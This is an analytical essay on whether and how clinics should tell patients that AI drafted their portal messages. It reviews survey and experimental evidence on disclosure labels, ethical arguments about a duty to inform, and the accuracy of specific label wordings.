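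An earlier study, *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also compared long AI replies with short human ones. Thirty volunteers rated replies to 59 real messages from Stanford's portal. The AI's replies averaged 1,471 characters and scored 3.96 out of 5 for satisfaction, while the clinicians' averaged 254 characters and scored 3.05. Longer clinician replies tended to satisfy readers more, but length made no detectable difference among the AI's. Doctors might therefore close part of the gap by writing a few more sentences themselves.

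Editing can also remove the advantage of AI drafts. The Duke participants read drafts that physicians had barely edited, while clinicians in live trials nearly always change something and sometimes cut a draft to half its length. If a clinician trims the reply to two lines but leaves the automatic label on it, the reply still carries the penalty for disclosure without much of what readers liked. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and patients may prefer replies from current models by a wider margin.

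The Duke sample also limits the result. Respondents were somewhat older than non-respondents (a median age of 57 against 53). Among those whose education was on record, about 80% of respondents had a degree, compared with 73% of non-respondents. They had volunteered to advise their health system and may have viewed it more favourably than most patients do, and none of them was waiting for news about their own lungs during the study.

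*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment, supports the finding that a message's content matters more than its label. Participants found advice more credible when they thought it came from a nurse rather than AI, but whether the advice matched their expectations made more difference than its supposed source. The woman with the cough might accept a labelled reply that fits what she already believes about her pills and resist a better one that surprises her.

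Readers' approval is also a poor test of whether a message is safe. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* (Mishuris, Murray and Pandita, 2026) comments on a review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026). Across ten studies in the review, readers rated AI answers about one standard deviation more empathetic than physicians' answers, a large difference. In one study, however, patients gave high ratings to AI answers that reviewers flagged as potentially harmful, and couldn't tell them from the rest. The draft about lisinopril would probably do well in the Duke survey, since it is polite and sounds careful, and few patients would notice that it doesn't ask about swelling.

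### Whether a physician's check removes the penalty

In the most direct test, now more than two years old, people did not mind AI much less when they were told that a doctor had checked its work. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) reported two online experiments in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. The first had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, and the second had 1,230 participants representative of the UK population. Everyone read the same four exchanges, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux.

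The researchers told one group that a physician had written the answers and another that an AI had. A third group saw the label "human + AI", which is the closest of the three to blended authorship. In the second experiment, the label meant that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented a chatbot's answers.

Readers in the first experiment rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was labeled "AI" or "human + AI" than when it was labeled as a physician's, by a little more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Ratings were no better under the "human + AI" label than under the "AI" label. The second experiment had the same pattern, and people in it were also less willing to follow the advice when they believed AI had been involved. The label did not affect how easy readers found the advice to understand.

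ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a physician had edited it, so only the label "human + AI" was accurate. Readers who saw that label liked the advice no better than readers who thought no doctor was involved.

In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues on Reddit questions, believing that a chatbot alone had written ChatGPT's replies lowered trust in them by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. The Duke label, which said Dr. T had checked the message, lowered satisfaction by only about a third as much compared with a human label. The physician's check may explain some of that difference, but the two studies also used different texts, participants and questions. The comparison by Reis and colleagues varied only the label, so it deserves more weight on this point. However, the doctor in that study was a stranger on an online platform, and patients may put more faith in a check by the clinician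 they wrote to.

Whether the doctor or the machine works first may matter more to patients than whether the doctor checks at all. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor. For some, the doctor's software only highlighted features in images of the eye, and for others it also suggested a diagnosis. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the software only highlighted features and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis.

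The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. Participants again rated diagnostic software less favourably than highlighting software when the doctor looked at the images and the output together. That difference disappeared when the doctor judged the images first and consulted the AI afterwards. In their written comments, participants raised the problem of anchoring on their own, worrying that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor.

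*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports a survey of 524 US adults. For a complex diagnosis, 63% put most trust in a physician working alone, 27% in a physician who reached a diagnosis and then consulted AI, and 8% in an AI that went first with a physician checking it. AI drafting usually follows the less trusted order, with AI going first, because the draft is on the screen when the clinician first reads the patient's message.

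Diagnosis is more serious than answering a message about a refill, so these figures may overstate how much patients object to AI drafts. They still suggest that patients would mind less if the clinician decided on the advice and the model only worded it, as in the lisinopril reply written from notes. Neither the Duke study nor the 2024 experiments tested a label describing that arrangement.

*Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a single-centre survey, found no meaningful drop in patients' confidence in physicians who were described as using language models for support. Many of these patients used language models themselves, some for health information. They had little confidence in recommendations from a model alone.

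### Rating a doctor instead of a message

A label disclosing that AI drafted a message may change a patient's opinion of the clinician as well as of the message. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with advertisements for invented family doctors. They randomly divided 1,276 US adults into four groups. One group saw an advertisement that didn't mention AI, and the other three saw one that mentioned AI for administrative work, diagnosis or treatment, respectively.

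The doctors who used AI scored lower on every measure, including competence and empathy. Trust averaged 3.88 out of 5 without AI, 3.66 with administrative AI, 3.62 with diagnostic AI and 3.61 with AI for treatment. Willingness to make an appointment dropped the most, from 3.61 without AI to 3.32 with administrative AI and about 3.15 with AI for diagnosis or treatment.

The administrative group is the most relevant to portal messages, since many clinicians regard the inbox as paperwork. Even administrative use of AI lowered trust by 0.22 points, and there were no significant differences among the three kinds of AI. The experiment gives hospitals little reason to expect that patients will dismiss AI drafting as office software.

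An advertisement may still make the penalty look larger than it would be in a clinic. Because an advertisement contains few facts, a line about AI stands out, and readers may wonder why a doctor would advertise it. The comparison group saw no equivalent line about another feature of the practice, so some of the fall could reflect discomfort with a strange advertisement rather than distrust of AI.

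In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (October 2026), Reis, Choi and colleagues continued this line of research by analysing responses from 1,030 US adults who each judged three advertisements. Four of the eight groups saw advertisements stating that the practice used AI tools for diagnosis and therapy, while the other four saw advertisements stating that it never used them.

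People rated the AI-using doctors as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them, recommend them, return after a first visit or follow their treatment plans. They were more inclined to get a second opinion, and would not travel as far, wait as long or pay as much to see these doctors. The statement about AI accounted for about 7% of the variation in willingness to book. In the 2025 experiment, the equivalent figure for diagnostic AI works out at about 4%.

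The larger figure doesn't show that the public has turned further against AI. The 2025 comparison group saw nothing about AI, while this one saw a promise never to use it, which may have appealed to some people. The gap here therefore combines a penalty for using AI with a possible reward for refusing it. Averaging three advertisements per person also reduces random variation, so the same effect accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains. The 2025 comparison is closer to the decision of a clinic choosing between labeling its use of AI and saying nothing.

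The penalty was larger among people under 45 on every measure except seeking a second opinion. Reis and colleagues suggest that younger people may know more about AI's limits. But they hadn't planned this analysis, and they didn't correct for testing many combinations of characteristics. Duke's researchers found no differences by age in the effect of their labels, although their participants were mostly older. Neither study supports the prediction that the penalty will fade as younger patients replace older ones, and the evidence that it will grow is also thin.

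### Choosing a visit

In the third kind of experiment, people choose between two visits instead of giving scores. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), 3,000 US adults imagined going to a clinic with a rash, where a booth takes a photograph and an AI model gives a first diagnosis. Each person compared six pairs of visits that varied at random in six respects, including how well the AI performed and whether a clinician was present. The features vary independently in this *conjoint* design, so researchers can estimate how much each one changes the chance that people pick a visit.

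A clinician's presence raised that chance by 18 percentage points. The AI's performance had an effect at least as large. Compared with an AI that did worse than a general practitioner, one that matched a general practitioner raised the chance by 19 points, one that matched a specialist by 25, and one that beat specialists by 32. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic each raised it by 11 points, and certification by the local hospital raised it by 8.

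Trust in the diagnosis followed much the same pattern. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, reports that an AI better than a specialist raised trust by 0.68 points on a five-point scale, again compared with one worse than a general practitioner. That is about five times the gap between the AI and human labels at Duke, but the two studies measured different things. Every visit in the conjoint study involved AI, so it can show what makes AI more acceptable to people who will get it anyway, but not whether they would have preferred a visit without it.

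For portal messages, this suggests that a line about how well the drafting system performs might reassure patients more than a notice saying only that AI was used. An accurate line might not be very reassuring, however, since the Mayo Clinic's raters thought most of Epic's drafts needed editing. Patients also can't easily check a hospital's claims about its own software.

The conjoint study found that people valued having a clinician present, while the 2024 study found that a physician's involvement didn't help AI-labelled advice. These findings may differ because a clinician in the room can look at the rash, ask questions and overrule the AI while the patient watches, whereas someone reading a message knows of the doctor's check only from a label. Nicholson Price, the legal scholar who doubts that rushed clinicians can oversee AI well, was a member of the conjoint team. The team's results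 don't rule out his concern, since they measure how much people value a clinician's presence and not how much safety it adds.

| Study | What people judged | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues | A reply to a patient | AI label, human label and no label | Satisfaction 0.13 points lower than with a human label and 0.09 lower than with none |
| Reis and colleagues, 2024 | Advice on a health platform | Physician, AI and "human + AI" as the stated source | Lower reliability and empathy under both AI labels |
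| Reis and colleagues, 2025 | An advertised doctor | Three uses of AI and no mention of AI | Trust 0.22 to 0.27 points lower with AI |
| Reis and colleagues, 2026 | An advertised doctor | AI use and a promise never to use it | Lower warmth, competence and willingness to book |
| Bracic and colleagues | A choice between two visits | Different ways of using AI | Better performance and a clinician's presence both raised trust |

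The penalty looks smallest in the Duke study, where people judged a whole reply and the label was only one part of what they read. The advertisements gave people much less information. A real patient has far more than either group, including her history with the clinician and whether the last advice worked. That information should reduce the effect of a single line about AI, but it could also make the line more hurtful if she had valued the messages because she thought her doctor wrote them.

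### Reactions that no experiment has measured

None of these experiments followed patients over months as they read messages from their own doctor. Participants in the Duke study read three replies from a stranger. Schaffernak and colleagues set their imagined visits in unfamiliar clinics so that people's feelings about their real doctors wouldn't interfere. This makes the experiment cleaner, but a label might change those feelings too. Over time, a patient might stop noticing the label, or she might come to feel that her doctor no longer writes to her.

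Cavalier and colleagues expect patients to get used to AI-written replies and care less about who the supposed author is. Later experiments don't show the penalty disappearing, since data from November 2025 still show people rating doctors lower for using AI. But the experiments used different participants and questions, and only repeated surveys with the same design could show a trend.

Most of the evidence on whether patients follow labelled advice comes from what people say they would do. Participants in the second 2024 experiment were less willing to follow advice when they believed AI was involved, and those in the 2026 advertisement study were less willing to follow the doctor's treatment plan. In the German experiments, trust fell when the software suggested a diagnosis, but willingness to follow the advice did not change significantly.

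The one measure of behaviour gives a different impression from the ratings. At the end of their second 2024 experiment, Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice. Similar shares of each group saved it: 19.3% of those who thought a physician had written the answers, 18.5% of those who thought AI had, and 22.9% of those with the combined label. Saving a link is a sign of curiosity and a much smaller step than taking a pill, so this doesn't show that labels leave behaviour unchanged. It does show that people don't necessarily avoid a source they rate lower.

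A field study could answer these questions, but none seems to exist yet. The live pilots that Guo and colleagues reviewed tracked how often clinicians used drafts, how much they edited them and how long the replies took. Mishuris and colleagues note that none of the studies in Richter's review was a randomised trial, followed patients over time or measured trust directly.

One proposal is to record what patients do after receiving an AI-drafted message, such as whether they ask follow-up questions, seek confirmation elsewhere, follow the advice or go for further care. If a woman received such a message about her cough, a researcher could check whether she phoned the clinic to ask if it was really from her doctor, and whether she collected her new prescription. Portals and pharmacies already hold much of this information.

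Measuring how the label affects patients' behaviour would require a trial that adds it to a random half of AI-drafted replies. Existing records can't isolate that effect, because at a hospital that labels its AI-drafted replies, clinicians wrote the unlabelled messages themselves, often to answer different kinds of question. Any difference in behaviour could come from the text or the question. In a trial, some patients would not be told that AI drafted their replies, as already happens at health systems that use no label.

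The case for silence may depend most on how patients react if they later discover that AI drafted their messages. The woman in Campos and colleagues' story was disappointed to learn that "Jennifer" was a chatbot, but that is one anecdote, and Jennifer was an invented person rather than a real clinician using AI drafts. None of the experiments measured how people's trust changed when they learned that AI had drafted several unlabelled messages they had already read.

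Without that measurement, a hospital can't conclude from the Duke results that silence keeps patients more satisfied. Suppose a label lowers every patient's satisfaction by 0.09 points per message, and one in ten patients who get no label eventually finds out about the AI. Silence then leaves patients more satisfied on average only if finding out lowers those patients' satisfaction by an average of less than 0.9 points per message. If half of them find out, the limit drops to 0.18 points. The share who find out will presumably rise as AI drafting gets more publicity, and a patient who learns about it from the news may start to doubt messages that her doctor wrote without AI.

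## Whether patients have a claim to be told

A clinician can avoid deceiving a patient and still owe her information. If a surgeon never mentions that an operation can damage a nerve, a patient who has never thought about nerves has no false belief about them but can rightly complain when her hand goes numb. Similarly, a patient who has never wondered who writes her portal messages may have a claim to know that AI drafts them. Having a claim means that the clinician or hospital wrongs her by keeping quiet, not merely that telling her would be kind or sensible. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, applies this stricter standard and concludes that clinicians who say nothing about AI do nothing morally objectionable.

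### Notice, consent and opting out

*Notice* means telling the patient about the AI. For the woman with the cough, it could be a line in the reply or a general statement on the portal. *Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems* (Hurley, Lang and Kostick-Quenet, 2025) proposes three purposes for notice: to inform patients about their care, to educate them and build trust, and to meet the standards of informed consent. A one-line label can inform patients about their care, but it can hardly meet the standards of informed consent.

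*Consent* means asking the patient first and going ahead only if she agrees. Drafts can appear within a minute of a message, so a clinic would have to ask before she writes, perhaps when she joins the portal. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, describe consent as "morally transformative" because it can make permissible an act, such as surgery, that would otherwise be unethical or illegal. Drafting a reply with software isn't an act of that kind, although a patient might want a say over who processes her data. A box to tick when she joins would also give her little choice, because she would have to accept the terms or go without care at that clinic. Spector-Bagdady and London call this "front-door consent".

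*Opting out* means the clinic uses AI by default but the patient can refuse it. To honour a refusal, the clinic would need software that keeps the draft off the clinician's screen, because a clinician who has read a draft may be influenced by it even when writing from scratch.

Some clinicians doubt that opting out can work. For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026) held three focus groups with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. One clinician knew of no way to turn off some of the models and worried that patients who objected might not be able to get care. Some participants therefore suggested telling patients about the AI without giving them a right to refuse it. The problem is smaller for portal replies, because clinicians can still write their own, and Stanford's pilot already excluded entire categories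 of message. But if clinicians come to depend on drafts, patients who opt out may get shorter or later replies.

In a widely discussed paper, *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, Mello, Char and Xu (2025) propose that what patients are owed depends on how likely an AI tool is to cause physical harm and whether patients could do anything useful if they knew about it. According to *Consent All the Way Down*, a commentary on Stanford Law School's site, tools that score high on both call for consent, tools that score high on one call for notice, and the rest call for neither. Mello and colleagues recommend telling patients when emails are AI-drafted, because a patient who knows "may be more likely to question something that seems odd".

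### Arguments for a duty to inform

The argument from respect for autonomy starts from the usual case for informed consent:

1. Patients have a right to make their own decisions about their care.
2. To exercise it, they need the information that a reasonable person in their position would find significant.
3. A reasonable patient would find it significant that AI drafted a message about her care.
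4. So clinicians owe her that information.

Lawyers call the kind of information described in the second premise *material*. Hardly anyone disputes that premise, but it is usually applied to decisions about whether to accept treatment. An appointment reminder involves no such decision, but the woman with the cough has to decide whether to keep taking her pills.

Hatherley rejects the third premise, following the legal scholar Glenn Cohen, who compares AI to other influences on a doctor's judgement that nobody expects doctors to list, such as half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last thirty patients. Hatherley also argues that reasonable patients wouldn't share an irrational aversion to algorithms, and that no one had shown that patients were averse to clinicians who use them.

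The last point is now out of date, because the advertisement experiments by Reis and colleagues have since found people less willing to book with doctors who use AI, though these experiments measured stated intentions rather than decisions about treatment. Wariness of AI may be a bias when the system outperforms doctors, but it is reasonable when a draft omits the question about swelling.

Cohen's comparison with a remembered lecture also suits the tools Hatherley discusses better than it suits AI drafts. Those tools advise the clinician, who then speaks to the patient, so their advice, like the lecture, reaches the patient through the clinician's own thinking. A draft can reach the patient word for word without anyone having thought about it. The comparison therefore works for replies that clinicians have properly considered, and becomes weaker as they approve drafts more carelessly.

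A second argument concerns how far the patient should rely on what she reads. Cavalier and colleagues hold that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including the source of a message. This establishes a duty to disclose only if AI drafts fail in ways a patient wouldn't expect from her own doctor, and if she could do something about it if she knew.

Disclosure could help the woman with the cough catch some errors. Suppose she reacted badly to a similar drug ten years ago, and the model never saw that part of her record. If she believes her doctor wrote the reply, she may assume that the doctor took the reaction into account. If she knows that software drafted it from a small part of her record, she has a reason to mention the reaction. But a label saying only that AI drafted the message wouldn't tell her how little of her record the software saw, and it wouldn't help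 her notice the missing question about swelling unless she already knew that swelling was a danger.

*Consent All the Way Down* raises this objection to Mello and colleagues. They argue that patients in hospital may struggle to absorb more information, but they also expect a daughter who knows that AI wrote a nursing summary about her mother to log on and check it for errors. The commentary objects that they give no reason to think she could do this. A patient would probably miss medical errors but notice errors about herself, so the chance to catch errors supports notice mainly for messages that depend on her history or circumstances.

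Cavalier and colleagues also appeal to the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. The clinician controls the prescription and the record, and knows how the reply was written, which the patient usually can't find out. If people with that much power shouldn't use it to keep relevant facts from those who depend on them, the clinician shouldn't hide the AI's role in writing the reply.

This argument isn't sufficient without the previous one, because clinicians know many things that patients don't and needn't recite them all. But it does show that the clinician should raise the subject, since a patient can't be expected to ask about software she has never heard of. If she does ask, the clinician should answer honestly. Clinicians generally have no legal duty to disclose, but the law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that a direct question is one of the exceptions.

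The argument from trust is that patients may lose trust if they discover later that AI drafted their messages. Ellertson and Sharp (2025), in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, warn that patients may interpret secrecy in health care as disrespectful, paternalistic or self-interested. Hospitals have good reason to tell patients now if many will eventually find out, and if finding out that way would damage their trust more than early notice would.

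Both conditions are guesses about how patients will behave, and no experiment has measured how late discovery affects trust in a real clinic. Even if both are true, they show only that silence is risky for the hospital. A hospital that could keep the secret forever would not face that risk, but a patient's claim to be told shouldn't depend on how well the hospital keeps secrets. The argument is most useful as a practical reason for managers who find the other arguments too abstract.

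### Arguments against

The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby raised the best-known doubts about disclosure in *An AI Bill of Rights* (2022), shortly before hospitals began using AI drafts. The paper responds to a White House blueprint that would give people a right to notice and explanation when automated systems affect them. Blumenthal-Barby supports transparency in principle but argues that telling patients merely that AI played a part "will likely mean little" to them, while explaining its workings and risks would probably overwhelm them. In research by Blumenthal-Barby's team, patients trusted their physicians and so trusted the AI systems their physicians used.

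These doubts are more convincing for a program that predicts survival with a heart pump than for a drafted message. Few patients can judge a prediction model, but most can understand "software wrote the first version of this and your doctor edited it". If trust in a physician extends to the physician's tools, telling patients that AI drafts messages should do little harm. The finding that trust extends this way also fits poorly with the later experiments, in which people rated doctors lower for using AI.

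Blumenthal-Barby also asks what makes AI different from the risk calculators that doctors use without mentioning them. Mello and colleagues list other such tools, including automatic readers of heart tracings and summaries from UpToDate, a medical reference service. Ashoo adds drug interaction alerts, and cites federal data in which 71% of hospitals reported predictive AI in their record systems in 2024. A participant in the Texas focus groups asked whether surgeons should also get permission for each type of suture. Ellertson and Sharp imagine a hospital that uses AI to choose its hand sanitiser supplier, and doubt that every bottle needs a label saying so.

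Patients read AI drafts, under a clinician's name, but never read what a risk calculator produces. This difference is a better reason to disclose the drafts than the argument that hospitals should have disclosed more of their tools all along, since nobody wants hospitals to disclose everything they use, such as hand sanitiser. Some of the Texas participants made a similar distinction, seeing no need to disclose risk calculators because such tools assist the physician and don't face the patient. The patient advocates and ethicists often agreed that patients should have notice of AI used in portal messages, while the physicians worried about overwhelming patients and adding to their own work.

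Notices also do nothing for people who don't read them. *Consent All the Way Down* compares AI disclosure to privacy policies, which fail because they rely on people to read them, understand them, evaluate the risk and then act. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University calculated in 2008 that reading all the privacy policies an average American encounters would take about 30 working days a year.

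Patients are more likely to read and understand a line at the foot of a portal reply than a privacy policy, at least until every message carries one and they stop noticing it. They can also act on it by phoning the clinic. But they can't evaluate what they are told, because they can't tell whether the clinician checked the draft for two minutes or not at all. The commentary proposes that someone competent do this evaluation on patients' behalf, but concedes that such intermediaries don't yet exist in health care.

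Hatherley fears that disclosure could even harm patients by letting hospitals and developers use the patient's knowledge of the AI as an excuse. Spector-Bagdady and London also argue that consent can't make up for a tool that isn't safe or effective. A hospital with bad drafts should fix them or stop using them. This is a good reason not to treat disclosure as a defence, but patients can have a claim both to be told and to a decent tool.

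The most serious argument against telling patients that AI drafted a message is that it may harm them by making them discount sound advice. Labeling messages this way lowers their ratings a little, and in one experiment people said they would be less willing to follow advice that involved AI. A patient might, for example, take a warning to call 911 about swelling less seriously, though it is just as urgent when AI drafted it.

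Suppose, for illustration, that 950 of 1,000 replies are sound and 50 are faulty. If a label leads 2% of patients to ignore sound advice and 20% to question faulty advice, 19 people are misled and 10 are protected. The label would then do more good than harm only if following the faulty advice were, on average, at least about twice as dangerous as ignoring the sound advice. Nobody seems to have measured these rates in real clinics, and small changes in them would reverse the result.

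Patients are also right to discount AI-drafted messages somewhat. In Biro's simulation, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, so a patient who trusts a lightly checked reply as fully as her doctor's own words trusts it too much. And a clinician who withholds a fact so that a patient will follow advice is managing her decision, even if the advice is good. Cavalier and colleagues conclude that possible dissatisfaction shouldn't prevent disclosure. That conclusion is easier to accept when disclosure slightly lowers satisfaction than when it leads a patient to ignore a warning.

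### What patients want and what they know

Most Americans say they want to know when AI is used in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of respondents to the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey called it extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI in their care. Only 7% called it not too important or not at all important. In an earlier survey that Mello and colleagues cite, 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified.

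The wish to be told extends to routine tasks. In the Pew survey, 81% of respondents wanted to know if AI analysed their scans, 80% if it explained their lab results, 72% if it took notes during a visit, 64% if it ordered refills and 56% if it scheduled an appointment. Pew didn't ask about drafted messages, but its results for the most similar tasks suggest that the share wanting to know would depend on what the message was about.

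Many people don't know whether their providers use AI. Of the 16% of Pew's respondents who said that providers had used it in their care, only 22% thought they understood very or extremely well how it was used. Among all respondents, 53% felt they had little or no say in the matter, and 63% wanted more say.

Physicians report far more use than patients do. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* gives a headline figure of 81%, which combines the 72% of physicians who used at least one kind of AI with another 9% who were unsure which kinds their practice used. The difference between 81% and 16% does not show that most patients are misinformed. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, which a patient might not count as AI in her own care, and a physician who uses AI may not have used it for every patient.

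Only 19% of the physicians used AI to draft portal replies, up from 9% in 2024, so many patients who think the messages they receive were written without AI may be right. The share of physicians using AI drafts will probably grow, since half of those who considered such drafts relevant to their practice were already using them or expected to within the year.

The physicians also ranked seven kinds of regulation by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their readiness to adopt it. Rules on disclosure to patients came last, with an average rank of 4.8, while clear rules on liability came first, with 3.0. The question was about what would win over physicians, so the low rank doesn't mean that they oppose telling patients. When Hu et al. (2025) interviewed 21 physicians who had piloted AI-drafted replies, the physicians themselves raised transparency and consent as ethical concerns.

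Patients can want to be told about AI use without objecting to it. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a post for the research network ARISE, describes a national survey published in the journal *BMJ Digital Health & AI*. Only about a quarter of respondents were comfortable with providers using AI, but nearly a third were neutral. Respondents who had used AI for their own health were much more likely than others to trust it to interpret test results (36.6% against 10.4%), though the survey can't show whether experience changed their minds or they were keener to begin with. Views could shift a good deal in either direction over the next few years.

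These wishes are evidence for a duty to disclose because materiality depends on what reasonable patients would find significant. The claim that no reasonable patient would care is hard to defend when 72% of adults call being told very important. The figures also cast doubt on the idea that notice would mean nothing to patients.

But patients' wish to be told doesn't by itself show that clinicians have a duty to tell them, because people can want information they have no right to. Hatherley imagines a homophobic society in which many patients would refuse treatment from a gay doctor. That preference wouldn't oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. A wish to know about AI is more respectable, but it still needs a good reason, such as the patient's need to judge how far to rely on the advice.

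Pew's respondents could also say yes without having to read another notice with every message or give up any of their doctor's time to hear about software. If a wish alone created a duty, hospitals would have to disclose AI in scheduling too, since 56% want that. A majority also can't speak for every patient, and Hurley told Kusterbeck (2025), for *Clinicians Need More Clarity on Ethical Obligations with AI*, that some may not want the information at all. Cavalier and colleagues suggest letting each patient choose whether to receive it, though they consider this hard to put into practice.

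### Three messages

A patient has almost no claim to be told that AI drafted a message like "Your appointment is on Thursday at nine." She can confirm the time with one call, she makes no medical decision because of it, and a wrong time causes the same trouble whether software or a receptionist wrote it. A general statement on the portal would satisfy most patients who want to know. Her claim is stronger if choosing the date involved a medical judgement. A patient with chest pain who is offered a visit in three weeks will infer that someone thought she could wait, and she has good reason to want to know whether anyone made that judgement.

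The woman with the cough has a much better claim to be told. She will act on the reply at home, and she knows things about her own history that may not have been in the model's input. Telling her that AI drafted the reply gives her a reason to mention them. Requiring her consent seems excessive, since she can question the reply before acting on it. But if she asks the clinic not to use AI for her messages, it should agree where it can.

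A patient's claim to be told also depends on how much her clinician contributed to the message. Kusterbeck describes a framework in which the ethicists Rose and Shapiro consider how independently a tool acts, and treat one that only informs the clinician much like existing decision support. A reply that the tool writes from the clinician's notes is close to that, so the case for notice is weak. When a clinician sends a draft unread, the tool has in effect acted alone. The clinic then owes the patient at least notice, though giving notice doesn't excuse the clinician's failure to read the draft.

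In practice, somebody has to decide which messages require notice. *Consent All the Way Down* points out that hospitals without the means to assess risk will tend to choose the category that requires no action. Requiring notice on every reply with medical advice would give them less discretion to do that, but it would also mean labelling some replies in which the AI did little more than tidy the clinician's sentences.

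A patient whose scan shows a possible cancer may need to be told about two AI systems, one that helped read the image and another that drafted the message explaining it. Suppose the message says that a lung mass is probably benign and recommends another scan in six months. She has to decide whether to wait, ask for a second opinion or press for a biopsy. If the words "probably benign" came from a model and her clinician merely left them in, she has a strong claim to know, because that bears directly on her decision.

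Telling her is also riskiest here, because a label might lead her to spend six months doubting well-founded reassurance or to skip a follow-up scan she needs. But phoning her to explain the finding and answer her questions is a better way to prevent that than leaving out the label.

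## How patients are told, and what the law requires

Clinics can tell patients about AI drafts by adding a line to each message, posting a general notice on their portal, or doing both. Many clinics have done neither. The New York Times' *That Message From Your Doctor?* reported in 2024 that many patients did not know software was writing replies to them.

### A line in the message or a notice on the portal

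A disclosure line in the message reaches the patient when she can use it. The woman with the cough would know that software had drafted the reply when she decided what to do about her pills. But a single line leaves little room to explain that the software was given only a small part of her record.

A general notice has room for that explanation, but the patient would probably see it once, when she joined the portal, and forget it before she asked about a cough. It also wouldn't identify which replies began as AI drafts. If one reply in five starts from a draft, a patient who remembers the notice may doubt all five, including the four her clinician wrote alone. A short line in each AI-drafted message, with a link to a fuller explanation, would avoid most of these problems.

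UC San Diego Health chose to tell patients with a line in the message that reads "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale, who all work at UC San Diego, explained the choice in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (NEJM AI, 2025).

Their reasons, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, are mainly about trust. Patients may notice AI-assisted replies, especially when they don't sound like the clinician, and start to question their authenticity. The hospital's committee also considered the objection that any mention of AI could worry patients. The Duke experiment gives that objection some support, since the AI label slightly lowered satisfaction, but the committee evidently thought secrecy was the greater risk.

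The argument that AI replies stand out will weaken as models get better at imitating each clinician's style. If a hospital's drafts sounded exactly like its doctors, the hospital would risk less by not disclosing them, but patients would have just as much reason to want to know.

By the time the article appeared, hundreds of other institutions had adopted the same tool without clear guidelines on telling patients about it. Longhurst and colleagues asked professional bodies, such as the American Medical Association and the National Academy of Medicine, to write some.

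### Five wordings that patients ranked

In a follow-up survey, the Duke team (Cavalier and colleagues) asked people to rank five label wordings by how comfortable each made them with Dr. T's use of automated tools, and 893 responded. The table shortens the wordings and shows average ranks calculated from the published percentages. A lower average means the wording made respondents more comfortable.

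| Main part of the wording | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" | 33% | 18% | 2.69 |
| "reviewed and edited by Dr. T. using automated tools" | 18% | 8% | 2.73 |
| "drafted with the assistance of automated tools", then reviewed and edited by Dr. T | 15% | 12% | 2.85 |
| "created with the help of text generation software", then checked for accuracy by Dr. T | 25% | 27% | 3.08 |
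| "reviewed and edited by Dr. T. using artificial intelligence" | 9% | 35% | 3.65 |

The wording that names Dr. T as the writer was ranked first most often, by a clear margin, but its average rank was almost the same as the runner-up's. Nearly a fifth of people liked it least, perhaps because they thought it overstated the doctor's role.

The wordings in the second and last rows are nearly identical, but one mentions "automated tools" and the other "artificial intelligence". They also describe the purpose differently, as improving the patient's "care experience" or as caring for the patient "more effectively". The "artificial intelligence" version did much worse, most likely because of the term itself. A hospital that chose its wording based on this survey would therefore avoid mentioning AI. But "automated tools" could mean a spelling checker, so patients may be more comfortable with the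 phrase partly because it tells them less.

Duke's main experiment used the wording about text generation software as its AI label. About a quarter of people ranked this wording first, and about a quarter ranked it last. A more popular label might lower satisfaction by less than the 0.09 points the researchers found, but this can't be confirmed from the survey, because people ranked the wordings without rating any messages that carried them.

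### Which wordings are true

The survey measured comfort, and people can be comfortable with a label that is false. If the clinician sends the lisinopril draft unread, all five Duke wordings and UC San Diego's line are false, because no person has written, reviewed, edited or checked the message.

If the clinician reads the draft and sends it unchanged, "reviewed and edited" is still false, because the clinician edited nothing. "Written by Dr. T." is false too, at least to anyone who thinks writing includes choosing the words. UC San Diego's line is also wrong because the software generated the whole message, not part of it. Only the wording about text generation software can be true, and only if the clinician checked the draft for accuracy.

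UC San Diego's line best suits the half-rewritten reply, because software generated part of it and the clinician reviewed and edited the rest. "Written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" is also fair, since the clinician wrote everything the patient has to act on. "Reviewed and edited by Dr. T. using automated tools" gets the roles backwards, because a reader would think the software helped the doctor edit, when the doctor edited what the software wrote.

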